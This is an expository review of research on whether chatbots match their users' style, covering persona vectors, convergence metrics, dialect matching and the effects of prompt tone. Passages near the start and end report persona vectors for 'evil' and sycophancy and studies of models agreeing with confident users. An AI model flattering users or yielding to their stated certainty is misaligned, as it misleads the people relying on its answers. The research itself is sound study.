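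Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find a vector for a character trait. From the trait's name and description, software writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's activations during the two kinds of response. Anthropic mainly tested evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), but also politeness, apathy, humour and optimism, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding the "evil" vector made a model talk about unethical acts, and adding the "sycophancy" vector made it flatter the user, which is causal evidence about broad traits.

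A separate experiment measured the model's activations before the reply began. The researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and combined each with different questions. The further a prompt moved the activations along the persona vector, the more the reply tended to show the trait. The context had therefore shifted the model's state before the model's own words could influence it. But the link between this shift and the reply is a correlation. The system prompts were also deliberately very different, and a vector that separates "be cruel" from "be kind" might not separate two ordinary messages that differ only in tone. Finally, the prompts told the model how to behave, so the experiment tested its response to instructions, not mirroring.

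Such directions appear very early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for four of them in 17 versions of OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its training on plain text. A base model doesn't reliably follow a system prompt, so the researchers described a character called Alex, put him in a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet, and had the model continue the text. They kept only coherent continuations that showed the trait or its opposite, and took the difference in average activations between the two groups.

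Vectors that could steer the model existed after 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The four traits developed at different rates. The "evil" vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while "humorous" hardly worked even at the end of pretraining. Vectors from early versions of the model still steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions (1 would mean the same direction). A second open model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results, but its earliest available version had already completed 1.4% of pretraining.

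Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that these directions help with next-token prediction, since pretraining has no explicit objective for learning them. This fits the latent-source formula, in which a predictor does better by inferring what kind of writer produced the text, but it doesn't show that the network computes a posterior. The steering results are causal, but three of the four traits have little to do with style. The exception is "impolite", which the researchers define as a rude or hostile tone and describe as a stylistic violation.

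### Directions for register and for a writer's style

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) provide the most direct evidence about style in *A Universal Vibe?*, a study of informal language in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google. They collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian with words that have both a literal and a slang sense. In English, for example, "sick" can describe a person with a fever or an impressive car. Only the surrounding text shows which sense is meant.

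The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a set of 131,072. They compared how often each feature was active on slang uses and on literal uses. They listed the 100 features most associated with slang in each language, at two depths in the network. Nine features appeared on all three languages' lists at one depth and ten at the other. When they shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the overlap averaged 0.74 features and never exceeded seven.

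That result is correlational, so Kialy and colleagues also tested causation. They averaged the directions of the ten shared features at the deeper layer and added the result to the activations while the model completed openings such as "I think that...". Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. In six languages not used to find the features, including Japanese, Thai and Amharic, average formality was 0.548 with the strongest push toward formal language and 0.245 with the strongest push toward informal language. Adding random features had no comparable effect.

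The features came from text that the model was reading, yet they also changed what it wrote. A network that mirrors a user's style could use this kind of shared representation. In one example, the model continued the opening "Yo, that party was...". Pushing the features toward informality produced "LIT last night!", while pushing them toward formality produced "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people". The formal push removed the casual tone even though the context was still casual. This comes close to a direct test of mirroring, but it is a single example, and most of the measured change came from pushes toward informality. A fuller test would suppress only these features at the user's words in a casual conversation and check whether the replies become more formal.

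There are other reasons for caution. Slang and literal uses differ in meaning and mood as well as register, so the features may partly represent enthusiasm or familiarity. The formality ratings agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation of 0.62). Kialy and colleagues tested only one model, and they point out that slang is just part of informal register, which also includes looser sentence structure.

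A single direction is too crude to capture how one person writes. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) took a sample of a person's writing and had a model rewrite it several times, each time reversing one aspect, such as by making figurative language literal. The difference in activations between the sample and each rewrite gave a separate direction for each aspect, such as tone, perspective or structure. The directions for one writer had much in common, but their differences often conflicted, and a simple average partly cancelled those differences out. Tran and colleagues combined four of the directions with a method that preserves more of the differences. When they added the result to the model's activations, the model rewrote other texts in a style closer to the sample than it did under other steering methods.

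They also gave the model the sample and told it to imitate the style. The outputs scored well on automatic measures of style, but largely because they reused the sample's wording. The steered outputs overlapped much less with the sample. Copying words and changing style more abstractly can therefore produce similar scores, and a measure of mirroring that counts shared words could confuse the two. The steering is causal evidence about style, but the researchers built the directions themselves, and a model may use other representations when it adapts to a user without being told to.

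### What the network represents about the user

A casual message also gives clues about its writer. The network might use "lol" and "u" to estimate that the user is young, and then write as people usually write to someone young. To look for such estimates, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu and colleagues used probes to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of an open chat model. Their dashboard displayed the estimates during a conversation and let the user change them to control the model's behaviour.

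A successful probe shows only a correlation. Sinclair and colleagues note that probes can pick up information in a network that doesn't affect its predictions. Intervening to change the estimate and seeing the reply change is stronger evidence that the network uses it. Both results concern the user's attributes, not the style of the reply, so they leave open how much mirroring depends on the network's estimates about the user. An experiment could test this by having users state their age and education outright in both casual and formal messages. If the probe's estimates stayed the same while the replies still changed register, the network would have to be responding to style through something other than those estimates.

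## How closely do models match the people they talk to?

People adjust their speech to whoever they are talking to, so we need a human comparison to judge whether a model matches its users closely, or too closely. Howard Giles and other social psychologists built communication accommodation theory from the observation that people shift their accents toward each other in conversation. As *The influence of firm’s feedbacks on user-generated content’s linguistic style matching* summarises the theory, speakers can become more like the other person (convergence), become less like them (divergence) or keep their own style (maintenance).

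Researchers disagree about why convergence happens. In Giles's theory, people converge for social reasons, such as to be liked, to show that they belong or to be understood. Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod attributed convergence to priming, which works automatically. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) points out that the disagreement matters for chatbots, because a program has no social motives but its words could still prime the reader.

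Kate Niederhoffer and James Pennebaker measured how closely two speakers match each other's style by comparing how often each uses function words, and called this linguistic style matching. *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models* (Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau, 2025) reviews evidence that people who match each other more tend to work together better and stay in relationships longer.

### Two ways to score a match

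The standard style-matching score compares the same quantity, a and b, in two texts:

style matching = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

If one turn has 12 words and the next has 30, the score for length is 1 − 18/42, or about 0.57. Turns of equal length score 1. For function words, a and b are the percentages of words that belong to one class, such as articles, and researchers average the scores over several classes. The score is the same whichever text comes first, so it doesn't show who adapted to whom. It also stays well above zero for two people who have never spoken to each other, because everyone who writes English uses articles and prepositions. It is therefore useful to compare the score with that of randomly paired texts.

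The study of ChatGPT logs by Blevins uses a measure that has a direction:

convergence = P(reply has feature | message has it) − P(reply has it)

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 user messages contain a negation such as "not". The model uses a negation in its replies to 140 of these 200 messages and to 400 of the other 800. The chance of a negation is therefore 0.70 in replies to messages that contain one and 0.54 (540/1,000) in all replies. The convergence score is the difference, 0.16. A score of zero would mean that a negation in the message did not change the chance of one in the reply, and a negative score would mean divergence.

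### Models in place of human speakers

An earlier paper, *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025), gave models the opening of a conversation between two people and had them take over one of the parts. The conversations came from three collections: everyday dialogues that English learners wrote, film scripts, and interviews on the American radio network NPR. After five turns of the original, the model wrote the sixth turn, the eighth and so on, while the other speaker's lines stayed as they were. The paper tested 16 models on each collection, making 48 cases. The models were the base and post-trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, in four sizes each.

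They compared each reply with the line that the human speaker had actually produced at that point, and with a random line from the same collection. They used four measures of how well a line matched the turn before it:

- style matching on length
- style matching on function words, averaged over nine classes
- overlap in proper nouns
- the share of the line's tokens that did not occur in the preceding turn, where a lower share means a closer match.

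The models matched the preceding turn significantly better than random lines did in 39 of the 48 cases on length, 41 on new tokens and all 48 on proper nouns. They also over-converged, matching significantly more than the human speakers did, in 30 cases on length (62.5%) and 38 on new tokens (79.2%). Over-convergence was less common on proper nouns (17 cases) and on function words (10% to 56% of cases, depending on the class of function word).

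The figure for length may be wrong. For all 16 models, the published tables give identical length scores for the film scripts and the radio interviews, to five decimal places, which suggests a copying error. All 16 scores exceed the human score for interviews, so up to 16 of the 30 cases could be based on incorrect numbers.

Post-trained models generally converged less than base models. The results for the largest Gemma model on the everyday dialogues are typical of that family:

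| Measure | Random line | Human speaker | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length match | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Function-word match | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Proper-noun overlap | 0.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| New tokens (lower is closer) | 79% | 76% | 69% | 76% |

The post-trained model matched the length and function words of the preceding turn slightly less than a random line did, but it repeated proper nouns over four times as often as the human speakers did. Larger models tended to converge a little less than smaller ones, though the trend was not statistically significant.

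Blevins and colleagues warn that a model can seem to converge on a class of words just because it rarely uses them. On the everyday dialogues, base models scored about 0.70 for quantifiers (words such as "some" and "many"), compared with 0.59 for people. Yet the largest base Llama model used fewer quantifiers than people did, whether or not the preceding turn contained one.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. About 27% of the human lines contained a quantifier. If the same is true of the preceding turns, and a pair of turns with no quantifiers counts as a perfect match, a model that never used a quantifier would score 1 after 73% of turns and 0 after the rest. Its average of 0.73 would be higher than any model's in the experiment, even though its use of quantifiers wouldn't depend on the context.

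Frequent use of a word class has the opposite effect and lowers the score. In one dialogue, a shop worker points to the medicine shelf. The base Gemma model answered "Thank you.", while the post-trained version answered "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" The preceding turn had no conjunction, so the "And" lowered the post-trained model's score. Such a low score may simply reflect a more talkative default style.

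The human baseline also varies. In the interviews, the original replies matched the preceding turn better than random replies did on eight of the nine classes of function words. In the film scripts, they did so on only one, perhaps because a screenwriter wrote both sides.

Blevins and colleagues also compared each model's first line with all five earlier turns. Human speakers resembled their own earlier turns more than their partner's. On most measures, the models' lines were likewise closer to the turns of the speaker they had replaced, except that they repeated proper nouns mainly from the turn just before. So the models continued one person's way of speaking as well as responding to another's. At the start of an ordinary chat, the assistant has no earlier turns to continue, so the user's message may have more influence on its style.

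The experiment differs from ordinary chat in other ways. The researchers cut every reply off at 40 tokens, which ruled out the long explanations that assistants often give. The other speaker's lines came from the original conversation, so they couldn't reflect anything new that the model wrote.

### ChatGPT and its users

Logs of real chats avoid these restrictions. Blevins took up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For human comparison, she used the same everyday dialogues and an online channel where people helped each other with the Ubuntu operating system. These are some of the convergence scores for English:

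| Feature | ChatGPT toward users | Users toward ChatGPT | People in everyday dialogues | People seeking help with Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words, average | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| Negations | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 | 0.012 |
| Articles | 0.041 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Quantifiers | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.084 | 0.040 |
| Nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.104 |

Users converged toward ChatGPT about as much as people converged toward each other, while ChatGPT converged considerably more toward its users. ChatGPT scored higher than its users in all eight languages. Its average scores were roughly two to three times theirs on function words, and three to four times on nouns.

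In English, much of the over-convergence on function words comes from negation. Without negation, ChatGPT averages 0.050 over the other eight classes, compared with 0.041 for the people in the everyday dialogues. Those people scored higher than ChatGPT on articles, conjunctions, prepositions and quantifiers. Even without negation, ChatGPT's average is about twice that of the people seeking help with Ubuntu. The high negation score may partly reflect the task, since someone who writes that a program won't start will probably get an answer about why it won't start.

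The formula also tends to give a higher score to the speaker who answers short messages. It can take this form:

convergence = P(message lacks feature) × [P(reply has it | message has it) − P(reply has it | message lacks it)]

The part in square brackets is how much the feature's presence in a message changes the chance that the reply contains it. In the earlier example, this difference is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, and 80% of user messages lack a negation, so ChatGPT's score is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. Suppose a negation in ChatGPT's reply also raises the chance of a negation in the user's next message by 0.20. Since 46% of ChatGPT's replies lack a negation, the user's score is 0.46 × 0.20 = 0.092. ChatGPT's score is almost twice the user's, although each responds equally to the other.

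These numbers are invented, but real replies are also much longer than user messages. In the GPT-4o conversations that Chen and colleagues studied, the median user message had 18 tokens and the median reply had 271. A longer text is more likely to contain any given class of word, which could account for some of the difference between ChatGPT and its users. Length is less likely to explain the difference between ChatGPT and people who talk to each other, because their messages are short too.

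The noun scores are harder to interpret as style, because an answer often has to reuse the question's nouns even when they have dictionary synonyms. For example, the English nouns Blevins scored include "code", "function" and "error". A long reply from ChatGPT also has more room to repeat the user's nouns than the user has in a short follow-up to repeat ChatGPT's.

Users and assistants also do different things in a conversation. A user who writes "thanks, now in French" has little reason to reuse words from the last answer. The assistant has to keep working with whatever the user supplied. Two people would probably match each other unequally too if one asked all the questions and the other wrote all the explanations. The Ubuntu conversations are a partial check on this, since one person asks for help and the other gives it. Their average scores on function words were nearly equal, at 0.022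 and 0.020, but both wrote short messages.

WildChat's users may not write like other chatbot users, because they agreed to let researchers record their conversations in return for free access. The models were all older ones from OpenAI, and the scores may not apply to later models, which have had different post-training.

### Responding to a user without sounding like one

ChatGPT seems to match its users' style less closely than another person would, although over-convergence might suggest the opposite. Durandard and colleagues scored style matching in whole English conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection that covers 25 models. ChatGPT averaged about 68% in WildChat. Averages in LMSYS-Chat-1M ranged from 63% for an early Llama model to 72% for Claude 2. Human conversations usually score between 83% and 94%, according to the makers of the word-counting software.

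Both results can be true because convergence measures how much a reply changes with the user's style, while the style-matching score measures how similar the two styles are. Suppose that personal pronouns make up 16% of a user's words. A model that normally uses 3% might use 5% in its reply to this user. The reply has moved toward the user, but its style-matching score for pronouns is only 1 − 11/21, or 0.48. A model with a strong default style could shift toward every user in this way and still sound like very few of them.

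*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a similar contrast in 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong. It reports a rate of about 77% for convergence in meaning and about 57% for divergence in language.

However, the human range of 83% to 94% is a weak benchmark, because scores depend on the setting, as Durandard and colleagues note, and the range didn't come from the conversations they studied. In the experiment by Blevins and colleagues, human speakers in the everyday dialogues scored only 0.54 on function words with the same basic formula. That experiment scored one turn at a time, and a turn of about 13 words often lacks a whole class of function words. Durandard and colleagues scored all of a speaker's words together, which makes the percentages more stable.

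The task also affects the score. When Durandard and colleagues had open models continue 571 passages from novels, the average scores were between 77% and 82%. They used different models, so the comparison with the chat logs isn't exact. But a model that continues a novel doesn't have to act as an assistant, and the original passage directly shows how the next paragraph should sound. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and in some families they did worse.

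### Does the match grow during a conversation?

Studies differ on whether models match users more closely as a conversation goes on and provides more evidence of how the user writes. Blevins found no consistent trend. She fitted 32 straight lines to the scores over successive turns, one for each combination of language, speaker and type of word. Only 10 had a statistically significant slope, some upward and some downward. On function words, for example, convergence rose in Russian and fell in Portuguese. Chang and Wang's *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures* reports that models and users do converge as they interact.

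Chen and colleagues found that the model's adaptation was strongest in its first reply. They studied 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, each with at least five messages from the user and five replies. For each message, they calculated how often it used ten classes of words, including pronouns, articles and hedges. They then measured how similar each reply was to the user's preceding message, and subtracted its similarity to a random user's message from another conversation. The difference was 0.171 for the first reply. It averaged 0.068 over the next ten replies and showed no further trend. The corresponding average for users was 0.037. (Blevins also reports 0.068 for ChatGPT, but on an unrelated scale.)

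Durandard and colleagues found a similar pattern in WildChat. The style-matching score fell from the first exchange to the second and then showed no significant change, possibly because the first reply depends only on the user's message and any system prompt, while later replies also depend on what the model has already written. Opening messages may also be easier to match. They often describe a whole task, whereas a follow-up may be only a few words long, which makes its percentages of function words unreliable. Chen and colleagues add that custom instructions or memory settings, which aren't recorded in the logs, may have made the first reply more similar.

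The human comparison was Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers. On the same measure, speakers were 0.031 less similar to their partners than to random speakers. This may be partly because one person often tells a story while the other says "yeah" and "uh-huh". Any positive score would exceed this negative baseline, so we can't use it to judge whether GPT-4o matches its users too much.

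Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, studied grammar by having GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B talk to copies of themselves about what makes a day good. The researchers wrote 17 personas with different ways of speaking and paired each with every other one. All the conversations had the same topic and neither speaker was an assistant, so two of the main objections to the ChatGPT logs don't apply.

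The researchers broke each sentence into grammatical rules, such as a verb followed by two noun phrases ("gave the policeman a toy"). For each rule a speaker used in the second half of a conversation, they checked whether the partner had used it in the first half, then made the same check with a random speaker from another conversation. Being in the same conversation multiplied the odds of repeating a rule of average frequency by about 1.22 for GPT-4o (a coefficient of 0.198) and 1.26 for people in Switchboard calls (0.228). For Llama, the paper gives a coefficient of 0.364 in one place and 0.505 in another, both higher than the human one.

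People in the Switchboard conversations converged on grammar but not on the function-word measure that Chen and colleagues used. Whether a model matches its partner more than people do depends heavily on the feature and how it is scored.

Kandra and colleagues also followed one pair of personas through more than 500 conversations for each model. The two speakers' grammar became more similar throughout, with the largest change near the start. They may have been adapting to each other, or the instructions that gave them their personas at the beginning may have lost their effect, letting both drift back to the same default style. The second explanation is less of a problem for the comparison with random conversations, because a shared default would make those speakers more similar too.

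### Three explanations for the matching

Blevins and colleagues hypothesize that models match their context because they learned from complete documents, many of which have one author and a consistent style, but they did not test this. The hypothesis fits the finding that base models usually match more than post-trained ones. It could also explain over-convergence, because a model that treats a conversation partly as the work of one author would repeat more than a second person would. But the models' lines were closer to the turns of the speaker they had replaced than to the other speaker's. If the hypothesis is right, models must therefore partly keep each speaker's style consistent separately, which would not explain why they match their partner.

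Another possibility is that models imitate human accommodation. Their training text includes interviews, forum threads and fictional dialogue in which people adapt to each other, and a model that predicts those people's words will reproduce the pattern even without their social motives. This would explain why the models distinguished between the two speakers, and why GPT-4o's adaptation in grammar was close to the human level.

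Imitation alone doesn't explain over-convergence, because a perfect predictor of human dialogue that sampled from its own probabilities would match its partner exactly as much as people do. The sampling settings may partly explain the over-convergence in the experiment with 16 models, where Blevins and colleagues used a temperature of 0.4. If a word from the preceding turn has a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative has 0.4, this temperature raises the repeated word's probability to 0.73. But it makes repetition rarer when repetition is the less likely option, so the overall effect is unclear without a comparison at a temperature of 1.

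The third explanation is that post-training rewards matching. People who rate replies may prefer those that sound like their own writing, and preference training would make such replies more common. If this were the main cause, post-trained models should match more than base models, but on most measures they match less. Rewards might still explain particular habits. Post-trained models repeated more proper nouns, for instance, perhaps because raters like answers that restate the subject of the question. The ChatGPT logs can't be used to test this, because they contain no conversations with base versions of the same models.

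Training on text is therefore the best-supported source of the matching, and post-training seems to reduce most of it. The evidence doesn't show whether the matching comes from learning consistency within documents or from imitating dialogue, and next-token training would reward a model for learning both. Researchers could test the two explanations by training one small model on text without dialogue and another on dialogue alone, then comparing how closely each matches a partner, but none of these studies did so.

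### Do people pick up the models' words?

Models also influence how people write and speak. Chen and colleagues found that users' function words gradually became more like GPT-4o's over ten turns, though only in their use of "I" and "you" words. Part of this change may be common to conversation in general, because people in the telephone calls also used "I" words less as they went on. Chen and colleagues also cite research that found signs of language models in up to 17.5% of computer science abstracts by early 2024. In biomedical abstracts, some words typical of models, such as "delves", became up to 28 times as frequent as expected. Many of these words probably came from models used to edit the text, so they are weak evidence that people have changed how they write. Speech is a better test, and Chen and colleagues cite causal evidence that language models have changed how people talk, although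 some speakers may be reading scripts that a model helped to write.

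## Which parts of a reply change when the prompt is worded or formatted differently?

When researchers send a model the same request in two styles, some features of the reply change much more than others. For example, current chatbots partly match a user's British spelling but hardly match informal writing.

### Reply length

The largest reported effects of tone are on length. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, gave four models 570 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge. Each question followed one of seven openings of similar length, which ranged from flattery ("Oh flawless, brilliant system") to a threat to wipe the model's environment. A system prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. These are the average lengths of the replies in tokens:

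| Tone of the opening | GPT-4o | GPT-5 nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 291 | 1,373 | 928 | 1,943 |
| Very polite | 286 | 1,379 | 895 | 1,979 |
| Polite | 277 | 1,366 | 939 | 2,195 |
| Neutral | 270 | 1,216 | 800 | 1,222 |
| Rude | 223 | 1,199 | 725 | 1,652 |
| Very rude | 261 | 1,278 | 798 | 1,822 |
| Threatening | 261 | 1,234 | 942 | 1,605 |

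The shortest average reply was 13 to 44% shorter than the longest, depending on the model. But much of this difference may have little to do with tone, because most of the openings also contain instructions. The model is told not to "give any extra text" in the rude opening, to leave out commentary in the very rude one, and to answer with a single letter in the neutral one. Only the flattering and very polite openings contain no instructions about length, speed or care. Average reply lengths after these two differ by 0.5 to 3.7%, but both are friendly, so comparing them can't show the effect of rudeness. The instructions don't explain all of the difference either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its longest replies after the threat, which included a demand for an instant answer.

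A better-controlled experiment found little effect on length. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from WildChat and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One was direct, and the other contained hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?"), words such as "we" and "together", and expressive adjectives such as "lovely". Human raters judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites kept the original task. The abstract reports shorter replies to the hedged versions, but in the detailed results word count differed significantly for only one of twelve combinations of model and document type, GPT-4's emails.

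The layout of a prompt made no clear difference to length either, at least for code. *PromptResponse* (2026) compared coding prompts in several formats, including plain text, markdown, JSON and YAML. The average length of the code ranged from 209 characters for plain prompts to 228 for markdown ones, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.849). However, *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites an earlier study by Sato in which polite prompts got more detailed answers. Tone may therefore affect length, but no experiment here isolates a strong effect.

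### Markdown and lists

Anthropic's tip about removing markdown from a prompt is part of its broader advice to match the prompt's formatting to the desired output, because the formatting "might influence Claude's response style". Anthropic gave the same advice for Claude 4 models in August 2025. The advice comes from people who see a great deal of Claude's output, but it is not a measurement.

Anthropic offers the tip to developers who still have trouble after telling the model directly what format to use, so it probably regards the effect as modest. It makes a stronger claim for examples, which its guide describes as one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. Examples are also part of the context, but a model may treat them as instructions to copy the format, so their effect isn't clearly mirroring.

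There seems to be no published controlled test of the tip about markdown. Recent experiments have varied prompt formatting but measured other things. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 instructions at once, in markdown or plain text, and measured how many they followed. Claude Sonnet 5's results never differed by more than 1.2 percentage points between the two formats. The clearest difference was for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which, when given 160 instructions, followed 4.8 percentage points more of them in plain text than in markdown. A model can follow instructions equally well in both formats and still answer one with bullet points and the other with paragraphs.

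A test of the tip would need requests that a model could reasonably answer either way, such as a comparison of renting and buying a flat. Each request would come in three versions with exactly the same words:

- one paragraph of plain text
- separate lines without any symbols
- separate lines with markdown headings, bold type and bullet points.

The version with plain separate lines matters because a request broken into items may lead a model to answer item by item, with or without bullet symbols. Researchers would count the headings, bullets and bold phrases per 100 words in the replies to each version. They could add a fourth version that asks for paragraphs, to compare the effect of the prompt's formatting with that of an instruction. The result would probably vary between models. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, already uses less formatting than earlier Claude models, so there is less for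 a plain prompt to remove.

### Formality and politeness

Van Koevering and Field found that the wording of a request had a clearer effect on formality than on length. GPT-4 wrote more formally in reply to direct requests than to hedged ones for all three kinds of document. The formality score compares noun-like words with verb-like ones. All four models also tended to use plainer language after hedged requests, though the effect was weak for resignation letters.

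The hedged requests contained 7 to 60 times as many polite expressions as the direct ones, but the replies did not differ significantly in politeness. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models base the level of politeness on the kind of document requested. For example, a resignation letter is usually polite no matter who asks for it or how.

They also argue that models weren't simply mirroring the requests, partly because the formality of a request explained only 3.7% of the variation in formality among the email replies. But the percentage can be this low even if a request's formality affects every reply. Suppose a formal request always raises the formality of the reply by 2 points, and replies to different requests otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. With equal numbers of formal and informal requests, the formality of the request contributes 1 to a total variance of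 26, or 3.8%. The rest comes from other differences, such as what each email is about. The paired comparison is better evidence of cause, and it found a difference.

A more serious problem is that some rewrites changed what the user seemed to want. One direct request began "Compose an email", and GPT-4's reply began with the subject line. The other version began "Let's compose an email together", and the reply opened with a sentence about being happy to help. That sentence is less formal than the email, so it could lower the score for the whole reply even if the two emails were equally formal.

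The hedges and other features came from research that finds them more often in women's language. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use them as a sign of the user's gender. To test this, they added an instruction to sign the document with a typical man's or woman's name. The name had almost no effect, while the wording had the same effect as before. This is some evidence against their suggestion, since a model that adjusted its writing to the user's gender should also respond to a name.

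The best test of register comes from Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*. They wrote 287 requests for advice, explanations, creative writing and other everyday tasks, and used rules to turn each one into informal English, formal English and several dialects with the same content. Their convergence ratio compares the change in the replies with the change in the requests:

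convergence ratio = (rate in replies to styled requests − rate in replies to standard requests) / (rate in styled requests − rate in standard requests)

Suppose the informal requests have informal features in 60% of the places where they could occur, and the standard requests have none. If replies to the informal requests have them in 3% of such places, and the other replies have none, the ratio is 0.03/0.60, or 0.05. A ratio of 1 would mean that the replies differed as much as the requests did. The score leaves out quotations and any run of four words that the reply shares with the request, so repeating the user's phrases doesn't raise it.

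For informal English, the ratios of five commercial chatbots ranged from 0.012 for Kimi-K2.5 to 0.053 for GPT-5.3, so the replies shifted at most about a twentieth as far as the requests. The reply "yep, freezes great!" in the rice example is much more casual than we would expect from these results, at least without a system prompt asking for a friendly tone.

Formal requests had more influence than informal ones. After preference training, the open model OLMo-2-7B had a ratio of 0.141 for formal English and 0.009 for informal English. This difference is surprising if assistants already write formally by default, since they would have more room to become casual than to become more formal. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) provides some evidence of such a default. When prompts gave no setting, models wrote about as formally as they did for news and school settings.

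Changing one feature of a reply can alter another, so researchers need to be careful about treating them as separate. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), models explicitly told to be concise also sounded less expert, and their replies won only 25.6% of head-to-head comparisons of how expert they seemed. If a user's short message also led to a shorter reply, a measure of expertise or formality might change simply because of the length.

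### Dialect and spelling

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested how GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 respond to dialect, using text by native speakers of ten varieties of English. The models mostly answered in standard English. Native speakers rated replies to the eight varieties other than standard American and British English as worse on several counts, including stereotyping (19% worse), demeaning content (25%) and condescension (15%). However, different speakers supplied the text, so the messages may have differed in content as well as dialect.

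Kou and colleagues avoid this problem because each of their requests has a twin in standard American English. They also tested much newer models. These are the convergence ratios for the five commercial chatbots:

| Chatbot | Informal English | British spelling | African American English | Singlish | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.053 | 0.187 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.022 | 0.207 | −0.003 | 0.020 | 0.148 |
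| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.013 | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.037 | 0.190 | 0.009 | 0.078 | 0.385 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.012 | 0.191 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.502 |

Every chatbot used more British spelling when the request did, but the increase was at most about a fifth of the difference between the requests. African American English had essentially no effect. For example, a user who wrote "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies" would get a reply with "keeps". The main change since 2024 is in Nigerian Pidgin, which Kimi-K2.5 used about half as often as its users did. None of the open models that Kou and colleagues tested came close to that after post-training.

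The models can use African American English, but they rarely do so unless asked. When told to reply in the user's dialect, OLMo-2-7B used the dialect's features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% by default. But when Fleisig and colleagues asked the older models to imitate the user's variety, the replies contained more stereotypes and showed less understanding of the message. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with text from Reddit and YouTube. Models adapted only slightly to the style of different social classes, often caricatured it, and were better at upper-class style.

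Preference training also seems to treat the varieties differently. In ten families of open models, Kou and colleagues compared two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English, and measured how much the training changed the probability of each. After they adjusted for the replies' length and original probability, the training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten families. Social prestige might explain this, but so might the kind of feature, since the British and Australian cues are spellings and many of the others are grammatical. The study can't separate these explanations.

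The rules that produced the dialect requests didn't reproduce how often real speakers use each feature, and nobody rated how natural the requests were, so a chatbot might respond differently to someone who actually writes in the dialect. It is also unclear how much matching users want. Kou and colleagues say that speakers of each variety should decide whether a model uses it with them.

The low ratios for informal English and dialect are compatible with the chat logs, where Blevins found strong convergence on function words. A model can use more negations in reply to a message full of them and still write standard English throughout.

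### Hedging

People discussing hedging can easily confuse how certain the user sounds, how certain the model sounds and how often the model is right. For example, if a user writes "I'm sure cooked rice keeps for two weeks in the fridge," a model could agree confidently, agree with a "probably", or correct the mistake with or without hedging.

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added expressions of certainty and uncertainty to trivia questions and checked whether the answers changed. An ideal model would ignore such expressions when they had no bearing on the facts. The researchers concluded that language models were poor at interpreting them.

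Later work has mostly studied users who make a claim. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) varies how a user presents an answer, for example by having the user be "very sure" of it. It cites earlier experiments in which a user's stated confidence affected how readily models accepted a claim. *SWAY* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which models were more sycophantic when the user made a statement than when the user asked a question, and even more so when the statement was in the first person. These results are about what the model agrees to, so they don't show whether it copies the user's tone of certainty.

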